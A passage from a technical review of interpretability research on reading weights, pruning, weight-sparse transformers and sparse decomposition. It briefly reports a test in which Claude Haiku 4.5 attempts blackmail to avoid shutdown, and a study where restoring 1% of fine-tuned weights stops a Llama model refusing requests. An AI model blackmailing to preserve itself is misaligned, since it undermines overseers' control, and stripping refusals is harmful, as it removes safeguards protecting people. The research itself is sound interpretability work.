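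To score a weight into a feature, the researchers first calculate how much the feature's activation would change without the weight, then how much that change would affect the output. This also works for inhibition. If a feature would have an activation of 10 but a source subtracts 12, the feature is off, and removing the weight would raise its activation to 10. TWERA, the activity-weighted score that Anthropic used on Haiku, would give this weight a score of zero. In most other respects, effectiveness is similar to ERA and TWERA, and Turner and colleagues advise against attaching much importance to the change of measure.

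A QK weight affects the output by shifting attention from one position to another. Let $v_k$ be what a head would add to the logits if it attended only to position $k$, and $\bar v$ what it adds with its actual attention pattern. Removing a QK weight that raises the score at position $k$ changes the logits by

$$\alpha\,(v_k - \bar v), \qquad \alpha = \frac{r - 1}{r}, \qquad r = 1 - A_k\big(1 - e^{-w}\big),$$

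plus a similar term for the effect through the transcoder. $A_k$ is the attention to position $k$, and $r$ is the factor by which the softmax denominator changes. For example, if a position receives half the attention and the weight doubles its share relative to the others, then $r$ is 0.75 and the attention falls to a third without the weight. If every position would contribute the same thing, $v_k$ equals $\bar v$ and the weight has no effect, however large it is. The QK scores are less exact than the others because the calculation assumes that the shift doesn't turn any features on or off.

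Research on autoencoders also supports measuring interference by its effects on real data. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) argues that the overlap between two feature directions is an incomplete measure, because features that overlap may rarely be active together. It instead measures how much each feature contributes to the reconstruction of another across the data. In autoencoders for handwritten digits and for language models, this measure captured interactions that overlap alone did not.

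### Whether a weight helps

Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the output, but not whether the change is an improvement. For that, Turner and colleagues use helpfulness, the average change in the loss when they remove a weight. If the loss rises, the weight was helpful, and if it falls, the weight was harmful. For a weight into one logit, they derive the exact formula

$$\text{helpfulness}(w) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\log\!\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + s w\,\mathbf{1}(j = t)\Big],$$

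where $t$ is the token that actually comes next, and $\mathbf{1}(j = t)$ is 1 if the weight promotes that token and 0 otherwise.

Removing a weight of 1 to a continuation with probability 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.006 when the continuation is wrong, because the other tokens become slightly more likely. When the continuation is right, removing the weight raises the loss by about 0.994. The weight therefore helps on average if the continuation is right more than about 0.6% of the time. Since "utions" never follows "IN", the positive weight between them can only be harmful.

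The same formula implies that a negative weight from one token to another that never follows it is always helpful, if only slightly. A model could have a huge number of such weights, because most tokens rarely or never follow a given token. A weight can therefore be helpful without being part of anything a person would recognise as a circuit.

Helpfulness takes much more data to measure than effectiveness. A typical weight improves some predictions and worsens others, and the two effects nearly cancel, so it can take a billion tokens to find out which is larger. For weights that don't lead directly to the logits, there is also no formula that is quick to compute. The researchers therefore measured helpfulness only for selected weights and random samples.

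### Chinese text, French endings and newlines

Reading the largest weights works very well for some features, such as a transcoder feature that responds to Chinese text. Its largest weights promote the East Asian full stop and the bytes that begin many Chinese characters, and its strongest negative weights suppress tokens such as " European" and " fran". These large weights are also very helpful, and sorting by effectiveness barely changes the list.

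Sorting weights by effectiveness doesn't give a clean description of a feature that responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French. The feature's largest weights promote tokens in Arabic script, and these weights are ineffective and harmful. Sorting moves them down the list, but other harmful weights are highly effective and remain mixed in with the helpful ones.

These examples concern a feature's effect on the output. The researchers also tried to explain what makes one feature fire. This feature responds strongly to newlines, and weakly to some other whitespace, in repeated blocks of declarations in languages such as Java and C#. Its largest positive weights come from position numbers, which suggests that it depends on a token's position in the text. The newline token's weight is small and positive, far down the list, and whitespace tokens have the strongest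 negative weights.

The position weights are misleading on their own, because position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two inputs almost cancelled across 271 texts. When one rose by 1, the other fell by about 0.99 on average. Their sum was roughly constant and never exceeded about 30% of the input needed to activate the feature.

The important input comes through attention from earlier tokens such as "public" and ");", which show that the text is code. Newlines and other whitespace receive similar amounts of this input, but negative weights raise the amount that the other whitespace needs. For example, suppose the feature fires when its total input exceeds 5, and attention supplies 6. If a newline adds 0.2, the total is 6.2 and the feature fires. If a space subtracts 4, the total is 2 and the feature stays off. Attention would have to supply more than 9 for the feature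 to fire on a space.

Sorting by effectiveness put the whitespace and newline weights at the top, because removing their inhibition would make the feature fire on the wrong tokens. Someone looking only for what excites the feature would probably miss these weights. To explain the feature, the researchers still had to add up the position inputs and examine attention on particular texts.

### Where the helpful weights are

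To check whether these examples were typical, Turner and colleagues sampled 1,111 weights from all six families, oversampling the most effective ones, and measured their helpfulness over a billion tokens.

Ineffective weights had almost no effect on the loss. At moderate effectiveness, helpful and harmful weights were mixed. The most effective weights were all helpful, and in every family the top one scored at least ten times higher than any harmful weight. Weight size did not produce such a consistent gap.

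This pattern makes sense because training changes weights according to their effect on the loss, so it strongly corrects harmful weights that often change the output and hardly corrects those that rarely do. However, there was no natural cutoff in effectiveness. The effectiveness of the weights from "IN", for example, varied by ten orders of magnitude without falling into separate groups.

### Pruning the expanded model

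If most virtual weights are useless, we should be able to remove them and interpret the rest. The researchers removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text.

| Weights kept | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 0.011 |
| 15% | 0.070 |

The full model improves on random guessing by 4.94 nats. Removing 70% of the weights loses about 0.2% of that improvement, and removing 85% loses about 1.4%. Pruning by effectiveness worked far better than pruning by size, except for negative weights from features to logits.

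But even 15% of the expanded model is about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Keeping only 1%, roughly the size of the original, made the model much worse. A person would therefore still have to read tens of millions of weights for a single-layer model that predicts text rather badly.

A low loss also doesn't guarantee that the remaining weights work the same way as the original model. The forum post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* presents evidence of this problem in circuits pruned from models trained with few nonzero weights.

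### Would a better score help?

Ranking the weights by helpfulness, the more direct measure, might work better. Measuring it for every weight was impractical, so Turner and colleagues took a random sample of 7,765. About 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, roughly 13% had no effect, and the rest were harmful on average.

The 47.6% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because random noise around zero would also make about half the weights look helpful. But when the researchers counted only helpful weights whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero, the share was still in the tens of percent. Many of these effects may be tiny, because with a billion tokens even a negligible effect can be statistically significant.

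In the sample, 2.43% of the weights accounted for 90% of the positive helpfulness, and 13.6% accounted for 99%. There were nearly as many harmful weights as helpful ones, but the total harm was about a thirteenth of the total help.

The 2.43% of weights that keep 90% of the helpfulness number about 8 million, nearly three times the size of the original model. That might be worthwhile if they were all easy to interpret, but 10% of the helpfulness is a lot to lose. If the effects added up, the model would lose a tenth of its improvement over guessing, raising the loss by about 0.5 nats. Keeping 99% would raise it by about 0.05 nats and require 13.6% of the weights. Pruning by effectiveness gave almost the same result, raising the loss by 0.07 nats with 15% of the weights kept.

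This calculation is crude because removing many weights together has different effects from removing them one at a time. Still, it suggests that even a perfect measurement of each weight's helpfulness would not lead to a much smaller model. Turner and colleagues conclude that no scoring method is likely to do much better, and that the main problem is the basis, meaning the choice of units between which they read the weights.

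### Dense in one basis, sparse in another

The number of weights a computation needs can depend heavily on how it is described. Suppose a model learns that each of 1,000 word-ending tokens makes each of 1,000 word-beginning tokens more likely. Describing this rule with direct connections between tokens takes a million weights, all of them helpful, so a filter should not remove any. Describing it with one feature for "ends a word" and another for "begins a word" takes 2,001 weights: 1,000 into the first feature, one between the two features, and 1,000 out of the second.

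Turner and colleagues say a better basis might use structure such as word beginnings and endings, languages, and parts of speech. They have shown that their current basis is dense, but they haven't found a better one, so they haven't shown that a sparse basis exists. They suggest using their two measures to recognise a better basis, because such a basis should let researchers discard the great majority of weights as ineffective or harmful.

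Transcoders don't settle the choice of basis, because different transcoders can divide the same computation differently. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared two of them on a prompt the model completes with "red". With a published set of transcoders, the attribution graph for the relevant layer contained only features that closely matched three neurons. With a transcoder they trained themselves, it contained several features that responded most strongly to the word "red". Two of these features picked out different groups of a single neuron's activations. This suggests that a transcoder can sometimes combine neurons with mixed meanings into clearer units. However, the evidence comes from one prompt, and Shabalin and Piotrowski call part of it weak.

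The original neurons may also be a better basis in large models than most researchers assumed. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire claimed that most neurons in large language models have one central meaning. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes his estimate that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. The estimate comes from a preliminary audit, and thezvi considers the work important but overstated. Even if the estimate is right, it may not apply to a model with only 1,024 neurons, since Cammarata says that larger models learn narrower neurons. Interference would also remain even if each neuron had one clear meaning, because the neurons' virtual weights pass through a residual stream with a limited number of dimensions.

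Another option, attribution-based parameter decomposition, represents a network's weights as a sum of simple components, trained so that only a few are active on any input. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the method recovers known mechanisms in toy models, including some spread over several layers, but no one has yet tested whether it can separate the intended circuit from interference when the interference is known. Turner and colleagues expect interference to return in the connections between components, because these also run through the residual stream.

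### What might not carry over

A one-layer model has no connections from one MLP feature to another, the kind that researchers found hardest to read in Haiku. Every weight in Turner and colleagues' model has a token, a position or a logit on at least one end. Individual tokens are so specific that grammar and spelling rules take an enormous number of weights to express. Features in the middle of a deeper model may already group tokens by language or part of speech, so their connections could be sparser. They could also be denser, because far more features share the limited space in the residual stream. The density measured here therefore can't be extrapolated to larger models.

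The model has no normalisation, which makes the measurements cleaner than they would be in most language models. With normalisation, removing one weight also changes the divisor, and so changes the contribution of every other path. The loss was still falling when training stopped, so further training might change the amount of interference, as it changed the pattern of interference in the toy models.

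Several of the transcoder's features have more than one meaning, and the researchers suspect that the attention heads do as well. A feature with two unrelated meanings needs weights for both, which would make the model look denser than it is. The researchers also don't score the error term, so the weights leave out the part of the MLP layer's output that the transcoder misses. These problems don't affect the "utions" example, which bypasses the transcoder.

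There are also reasons to think a better filter would help more. Scoring weights one at a time can overrate pairs that cancel each other out, as the newline feature's two position inputs nearly do. In tests on four language models, Arora and colleagues found that jointly learning which components to keep, such as attention heads and MLP layers, worked better than scoring each one separately. They also applied their method to the changes that fine-tuning made to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and restoring 1% of the weights to their earlier values stopped the model refusing requests. A similar search through 331 million virtual weights may therefore be feasible, and it could find a smaller set than the helpfulness sample suggests.

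Some helpful weights may also be side effects of compression, like the useful interference between correlated features that *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* describes. The helpfulness criterion counts these weights as real. If many of the small helpful weights are such side effects, the density partly reflects how the model stores correlated information, which is another reason to look for a different basis.

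### Cheaper scores on larger models

Computing either effectiveness or helpfulness for every weight in a frontier model is impractical, so researchers still need substitutes that require less compute, such as TWERA. A test in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) suggests that TWERA can help identify what a feature does, even if it can't produce a readable map of the whole model.

The researchers compared two features that both respond to the word "green" and promote similar tokens. TWERA linked one mainly to features for hexadecimal colour codes, and the other to features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The model normally answers "Green" when asked for the colour of grass. Inhibiting the colour-naming feature changed this answer to "Red", while inhibiting the colour-code feature had no effect. But when the researchers asked for the hexadecimal value of green,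 inhibiting the colour-code feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which affected the model's behaviour on a given prompt. They asked the language model Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group, and scored the position of the correct one from 0 (first) to 1 (last), so random guessing would average 0.5. When Opus 4.7 was given only the texts that most activated each feature, the score was 0.457. Adding the tokens each feature promotes improved it only to 0.446, while adding the downstream features with the highest TWERA improved it to 0.381. With all three kinds of information, the score was 0.355.

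The improvement is modest, and the test was very small. Anthropic also tried the approach on several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a scenario in which the model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Only one feature had downstream connections suggesting that the model would act on desperation rather than describe it. That feature was also the only one that made the model attempt blackmail when researchers increased its activation.

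## Transformers trained with few nonzero weights

Turner and colleagues needed tens of millions of virtual weights to describe a one-layer model, and they blamed the units those weights connected. One way to get better units is to train a model limited to a few connections, so that its own neurons are simple enough to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*.

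### Keeping only the largest weights

The models are similar to GPT-2 but learn only Python code. After each training step, the procedure sets all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. It keeps all the weights at first, then gradually keeps fewer, usually over the first half of training. A zeroed weight still receives updates, so it can return if it grows large enough. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

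The researchers also limit activations, keeping only the largest quarter of the values wherever a layer reads, computes or writes. The one exception to weight sparsity is a dense table from the current token to the next, which stores common pairs of tokens so that the sparse weights don't have to.

The individual coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary in an ordinary transformer, but training under a limit on nonzero weights makes them meaningful. This is because rotating the coordinates usually turns zero weights into nonzero ones. For example, a neuron with input weights (1, 0) has one nonzero weight, but a 45-degree rotation changes its weights to (0.71, 0.71), which are both nonzero. The limit therefore favours models whose concepts line up with single coordinates, which Gao and colleagues call residual channels.

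Training with few nonzero weights also removes most virtual weights. Two neurons in different layers have a virtual weight only if one writes to a channel that the other reads. Suppose one neuron writes to four of 2,048 channels and another reads from four, all chosen at random. The chance that they share a channel is less than 1%, so nearly all such pairs have a virtual weight of exactly zero. The forum post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* calls this the method's big advantage, because one can be sure that the interactions are sparse and include no interference weights. This slightly overstates the case, because a weight that is still nonzero after training can harm some predictions. Gao and colleagues also found concepts spread over several nodes that had other functions too, though this happened much less than in dense models.

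### Pruning to one task

Even a sparse model has too many weights to read at once, so the researchers extract the part that performs a particular task. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations. In one, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must follow a variable's name with ".add" if the variable is a set and "+=" if it is a string.

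A circuit consists of nodes and edges. A node is a single neuron, a single entry of a head's query, key or value vector, or a layer's reading from or writing to one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The pruning procedure gives each node $i$ an adjustable number $\tau_i$ and replaces the node's activation $x_i$ by

$$m_i\,x_i + (1 - m_i)\,\mu_i, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \tau_i > 0, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

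where $\mu_i$ is the node's average activation on the training text. A node with $m_i = 0$ therefore carries no information about the prompt. The procedure adjusts the numbers to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for every node it keeps. It uses the same selection for every prompt and every token position. The usual target is a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct continuation.

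### Closing a quotation mark

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The model's vocabulary has one token for an opening bracket followed by a double quotation mark and another for an opening bracket followed by a single quotation mark. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to these tokens. One is positive for both, so it detects an opening quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

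A head in layer 10 then uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second neuron's output as its value, with a roughly constant query. Suppose the opening mark gets an attention score of 5 and ten other tokens get 0. The mark then receives e⁵/(e⁵ + 10), or about 94%, of the attention. If the value is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head writes about 0.94 or −0.94 at the current position. A positive output raises the logit of the closing double mark, and a negative output raises the logit of the closing single mark.

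This circuit explains why the head attends to the opening mark, which an attribution graph with frozen attention does not. The same nine weights also cover every string in the task. The constant query is a simplification, but replacing the real query with a constant on all training text increased the loss by only 0.000026 nats per token.

### Fooling a bracket counter

The researchers worked out two more circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose all three because the circuits looked simple. One circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, and the researchers used it to make predictions about new inputs.

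The model detects opening brackets, and a head with nearly uniform attention averages the detector's output over the text so far. A second head uses this average as a measure of nesting depth and responds only if it exceeds a threshold. Suppose the detector outputs 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. After ten tokens, the average is 0.1 for a flat list, which has one opening bracket, and 0.2 for a nested list, which has two, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But after 20 tokens, the average for a nested list is also 0.1, so the model should misclassify it as flat. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a flat list should cause the opposite error.

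Both tricks worked. The first worked on the pruned circuit, the whole model, and dense models of similar ability. The researchers derived the failures from the mechanism, so this is probably the best evidence in the study that a reading of the weights describes the model.

### Smaller circuits at a high price

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model with about the same loss on Python code. For any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits had on average about one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's. Removing a circuit's nodes from the sparse model made it much worse at the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

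A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights prevent this. The researchers expect better software to help but doubt that such models can ever approach the efficiency of dense ones.

Making a model of fixed size sparser made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made the circuits smaller and the predictions better, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger, so it did not improve the trade-off between circuit size and prediction quality.

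The forum announcement of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* described the paper's circuits as "global rather than datapoint dependent". This is true within a task, because one circuit covers all of the task's prompts, but each circuit describes only what its nodes do for that task. For example, the two neurons and two attention channels in the quotation circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network. The circuit uses nine of them, and the other 32 may do something else.

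The bracket circuit is much more entangled. Its six main channels have 283 edges, and the parts the researchers did not describe have another 1,217. They thought it might be possible to find the quotation circuit without task data, but difficult to find the bracket circuit that way. Nodes can also have several meanings on ordinary code. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) shows a neuron in the model whose strongest positive activations are on the keyword "for" and whose strongest negative ones are on the function name "sorted".

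### Readable circuits that misdescribe the model

The pruning procedure searches for any set of nodes that does well on a task, which isn't necessarily the set the model uses. There are more than 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 30 nodes out of 10,000, so some may work by accident. Earlier studies of vision models found that a network with random weights could perform well after parts of it were removed.

In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori tested whether this was a problem here. He trained two-layer models on simple English stories and pruned them on three tasks. One task was to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and a similar sentence about Mia with "she". Gao and colleagues' main result mostly held up. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two of the tasks, but on the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two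 of the three sparse models did. The circuits also looked readable.

Drori then ran four tests of whether the circuits were faithful to the model:

- He changed the pronoun task to nonsense, so that "when leo went to the woods," had to continue with "is" and the same sentence about Rita with "when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task needed about 10.
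- In the full model, a head attended strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit had no query or key nodes, so the head attended equally to every token. It still worked because the value nodes it kept responded almost only to names.
- Some nodes had different functions before and after pruning. One told questions from statements in the pruned circuit, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence did not indicate whether the sentence was a question.
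- He checked whether the circuits behaved like the model on slightly different prompts.

For the last test, Drori used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the next word should be "him". Because the two people in the pruning data always had opposite genders, a circuit could match the first name's gender, which is correct, or pick the opposite of the second name's gender. Only the first rule works when both people have the same gender, and the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on such sentences. Drori pruned the model 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero on the same-gender sentences, so they used the wrong rule.

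Normalisation may be part of the explanation. Suppose the full model writes a total of 10 in the direction of the right answer, and normalisation divides this by 20, giving 0.5. A circuit that writes only 1 in that direction gets the same 0.5 if pruning also reduces the divisor to 2. With the original divisor, it would get 0.05. When Drori froze the divisors at their original values, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. But freezing the divisors did not reliably make the circuits more faithful. It made circuits from the larger of two models generalise better and those from the smaller model generalise worse.

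Drori set removed nodes to zero, while the original procedure set them to their average. He chose zero because it usually gave smaller circuits, but he later thought that averages might have given more faithful ones. With averages, even the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. A commenter on the post, however, reported that averages had generally given smaller circuits in their own experiments. Because the procedures differed, Drori's results don't show how often the published Python circuits are wrong.

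Still, the tests are strong evidence that a small circuit and a low loss aren't enough to show that the circuit works the way the full model does. Gao and colleagues showed that removing a circuit damages the task, but a node can be necessary in the full model and do a different job in the circuit. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't meet stricter standards, such as being able to swap an irrelevant node's activation for any value it takes on real text. Drori's criticism applies less to the bracket counter, where a prediction held in the full model.

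Another commenter had seen the same problem when pruning models split into learned parameter components. When many nodes are removed at once, pruning can select ones whose effects cancel in just the right way. The commenter suggested letting an adversary choose which of the unneeded nodes to remove, so that a circuit passes only if it works whichever ones are removed. Drori concluded that the pruning procedure was flawed and that his results had little bearing on whether training with sparse weights is a good idea.

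### When does a single weight matter?

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, July 2026) removes one weight at a time from an otherwise intact model to find out when that weight matters across all of the model's training text. This method doesn't require choosing a task or pruning the model.

The method sets a weight to zero and measures how much the model's predictions change at every position in a body of text. It then collects the most affected positions, which together account for 90% of the total change, along with eight tokens on either side of each. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, uses these passages to write 100 candidate descriptions of what they have in common. Each description is a short Python function, called a predicate, that returns true or false for every position. For one weight in the sparse Python model,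 the best predicate returned true if the current token was "import" or "from".

To score a predicate $f$, they remove the weight everywhere and restore it only where $f$ is true. Let $L_0$ be the loss of the intact model, $L_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ the loss with the weight restored where $f$ is true. The two scores are

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{L_{\neg f} - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0},$$

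where $L_{\neg f}$ is the loss with the weight restored only where $f$ is false. The denominator is the quantity that Turner and colleagues call helpfulness.

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.340 to 2.350. If restoring it where the predicate is true lowers the loss to 2.341, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.348, the inverse is 0.2. A good predicate has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0, so the score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse, here 0.8. The weight counts as interpretable if the score is at least 0.75 and the predicate is true at no more than half of all positions. A predicate that picked positions at random under this limit would score at most about 0.5. The weight for "import" and "from" had a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0.

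### How many weights pass

With 100 attempts per weight, some predicates will fit the sample by luck. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore tested each chosen predicate on text that Gemini had not seen, first on one slice and then on ten more. Under their strictest test, a weight is robust if its average score over the ten slices is at least 0.75 and clearly above what an uninterpretable weight would get, given how much its score varies.

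They sampled nonzero MLP weights from two sparse models and two dense ones. The sparse models were the Python model of Gao and colleagues and one of Drori's story models. The dense models were Pythia-70M and a story model with the same architecture as Drori's sparse one.

| Model | Same text | One held-out slice | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python model, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Story model, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
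| Story model, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models make the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training data. The sparse model's rate is about twice the dense model's on one held-out slice and more than six times as high on the robust test. The ratio grows, which the researchers describe as a widening gap, but the difference in rates is about eight percentage points in every column.

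The abstract gives the interpretable share of weights in the sparse models as 12 to 31%. This range lies between the held-out rates and the robust ones, but it isn't in the table, and the researchers don't explain how they arrived at it. An ICML 2026 abstract for the same study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which matches the rates on one held-out slice. The robust rates of 15.0% and 9.6% are safer to use, because a single slice can make a predicate look better than it is. In Pythia-70M, only 47% of the variation in scores between weights persisted across slices, compared with around 85 to 90% in the sparse models.

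The rates also depend on the language model that writes the predicates. Switching between four language models changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the ranking of the four tested models stayed the same. The rates are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how much of a model people can understand.

Weights with a larger effect on the loss were easier to explain. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights whose removal changed the loss by at least 0.0001 nats passed the robust test. Few weights in the dense models had an effect that large. Part of the difference between sparse and dense models may therefore arise because a single weight in a dense model has too little effect to measure, whether or not it has a clear function.

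Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also say that most of the sparse models' parameters have an explanation if one counts the zeros, which trivially do nothing. About 99% of the Python model's weights are zero, so this would be true of that model even if nobody could explain any of its nonzero weights.

### When a weight matters and what it does

Most of the predicates only check whether the current token is on a short list, and even the longer ones rarely involve more than two or three neighbouring tokens. Some weights need more context, such as one in the quotation circuit that stops the model from closing a string too early. The best predicate based only on the current token scored −0.98, because the same token can appear inside or outside a string. Allowing the predicate to look back up to eight tokens raised the score to 0.83. A weight that depends on grammar, or on something much earlier in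 the text, would probably fail the test even if its function were simple.

Reading a neuron's weights separately can reveal more than reading its activations. One neuron in the sparse story model responds to speech verbs such as "whispered" and "announced", and looks like a simple detector for them. It has 86 nonzero input weights, and the researchers examined the 20 with the largest effects. Six raise the neuron's activation on speech verbs, three lower it on verbs such as "thought" and "believed", and one lowers it on "would" and "could". The others respond to punctuation or particular words. Not all of the predicates for these weights pass the test; the one for "would" and "could" had a recovery of only 0.27.

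The method is prompt-independent, but it needs text as well as the weights, both to find where a weight matters and to test the predicate. The Python model's training data isn't public, so the researchers used a different collection of Python code. They did not test whether the predicates still work on unusual kinds of text, where a global description would be most useful.

A predicate also leaves out what the weight computes. It may correctly specify that a weight matters at "import" and "from", but not which next tokens the weight makes more likely or how it works with other weights to do so. Because the method removes one weight at a time, it can also miss a weight if another weight compensates for its removal.

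### Sparse weights for existing models

These results all concern small models trained for the purpose. To connect them to an ordinary model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" to an existing dense one. Before each attention and MLP layer, one part of a bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another translates them back. During training, they also run mixtures of the two models, for example with early layers from the dense model and later ones from the sparse model, and train the output to match the dense model's.

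In the test, both models had four layers. The researchers found a channel in the sparse model that distinguished single from double quotation marks. They calculated how its value would change if a double mark became a single one, and added the translated change to the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

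This suggests that the sparse channel corresponds to something the dense model uses, but it doesn't show that the dense model computes it by the same steps. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. A sparse copy of a frontier model would take far too much compute, so they suggest training a sparse model only for a narrow and important kind of text, such as text involving deception or refusals.

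Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a second model. They approximate an existing weight matrix $W$ by the product of two sparse matrices, $A$ and $B$. If $h$ is the input to the matrix, then

$$hW \approx hAB = \sum_i (h \cdot a_i)\, b_i,$$

where $a_i$ is a column of $A$ and $b_i$ is the matching row of $B$. Each pair acts as a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. This can greatly reduce the number of connections. If each of 1,000 inputs has the same weight to each of 1,000 outputs, $W$ has a million nonzero entries, but a single unit with 2,000 weights does the same job.

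Real matrices are less regular, so the factorization is only approximate. The method limits the number of nonzero entries in $A$ and $B$ and minimises the average of $\lVert hW - hAB \rVert^2$ over a small sample of the model's activations. According to *Sparse Weight Decomposition Checkpoints*, replacing one MLP matrix in GPT-2 small took 16,384 tokens of text. The replacement raised the loss by about 0.0009 nats at a sparsity setting of 50% and by about 0.008 nats at 75%.

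Yan and colleagues report that their method matched the accuracy of transcoders and other trained replacements with less than 1% of the data. They also compared circuits for standard tasks such as indirect object identification. At matched accuracy, they could preserve a task by keeping fewer connections, or disrupt it by removing fewer. They tested single matrices in models with up to 27 billion parameters. When they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small at once, errors accumulated from layer to layer, so they had to retrain the nonzero values.

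A circuit with fewer connections can still be hard to interpret, because its units read from and write to the dense model's neurons and residual coordinates, which may have several meanings or none. When Yan and colleagues replace a single matrix, the circuit covers only that matrix, and the rest of the dense model runs as before. However, they rank units by estimated contribution instead of searching for the set with the lowest loss, which probably makes the accidental solutions that Drori found less likely.

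One version of the method uses no data and directly minimises the difference between $W$ and $AB$. It treats all possible inputs as equally important, so it can waste some of its limited weights on inputs that the model rarely receives. Choosing a circuit from the resulting factors still requires examples of a task.
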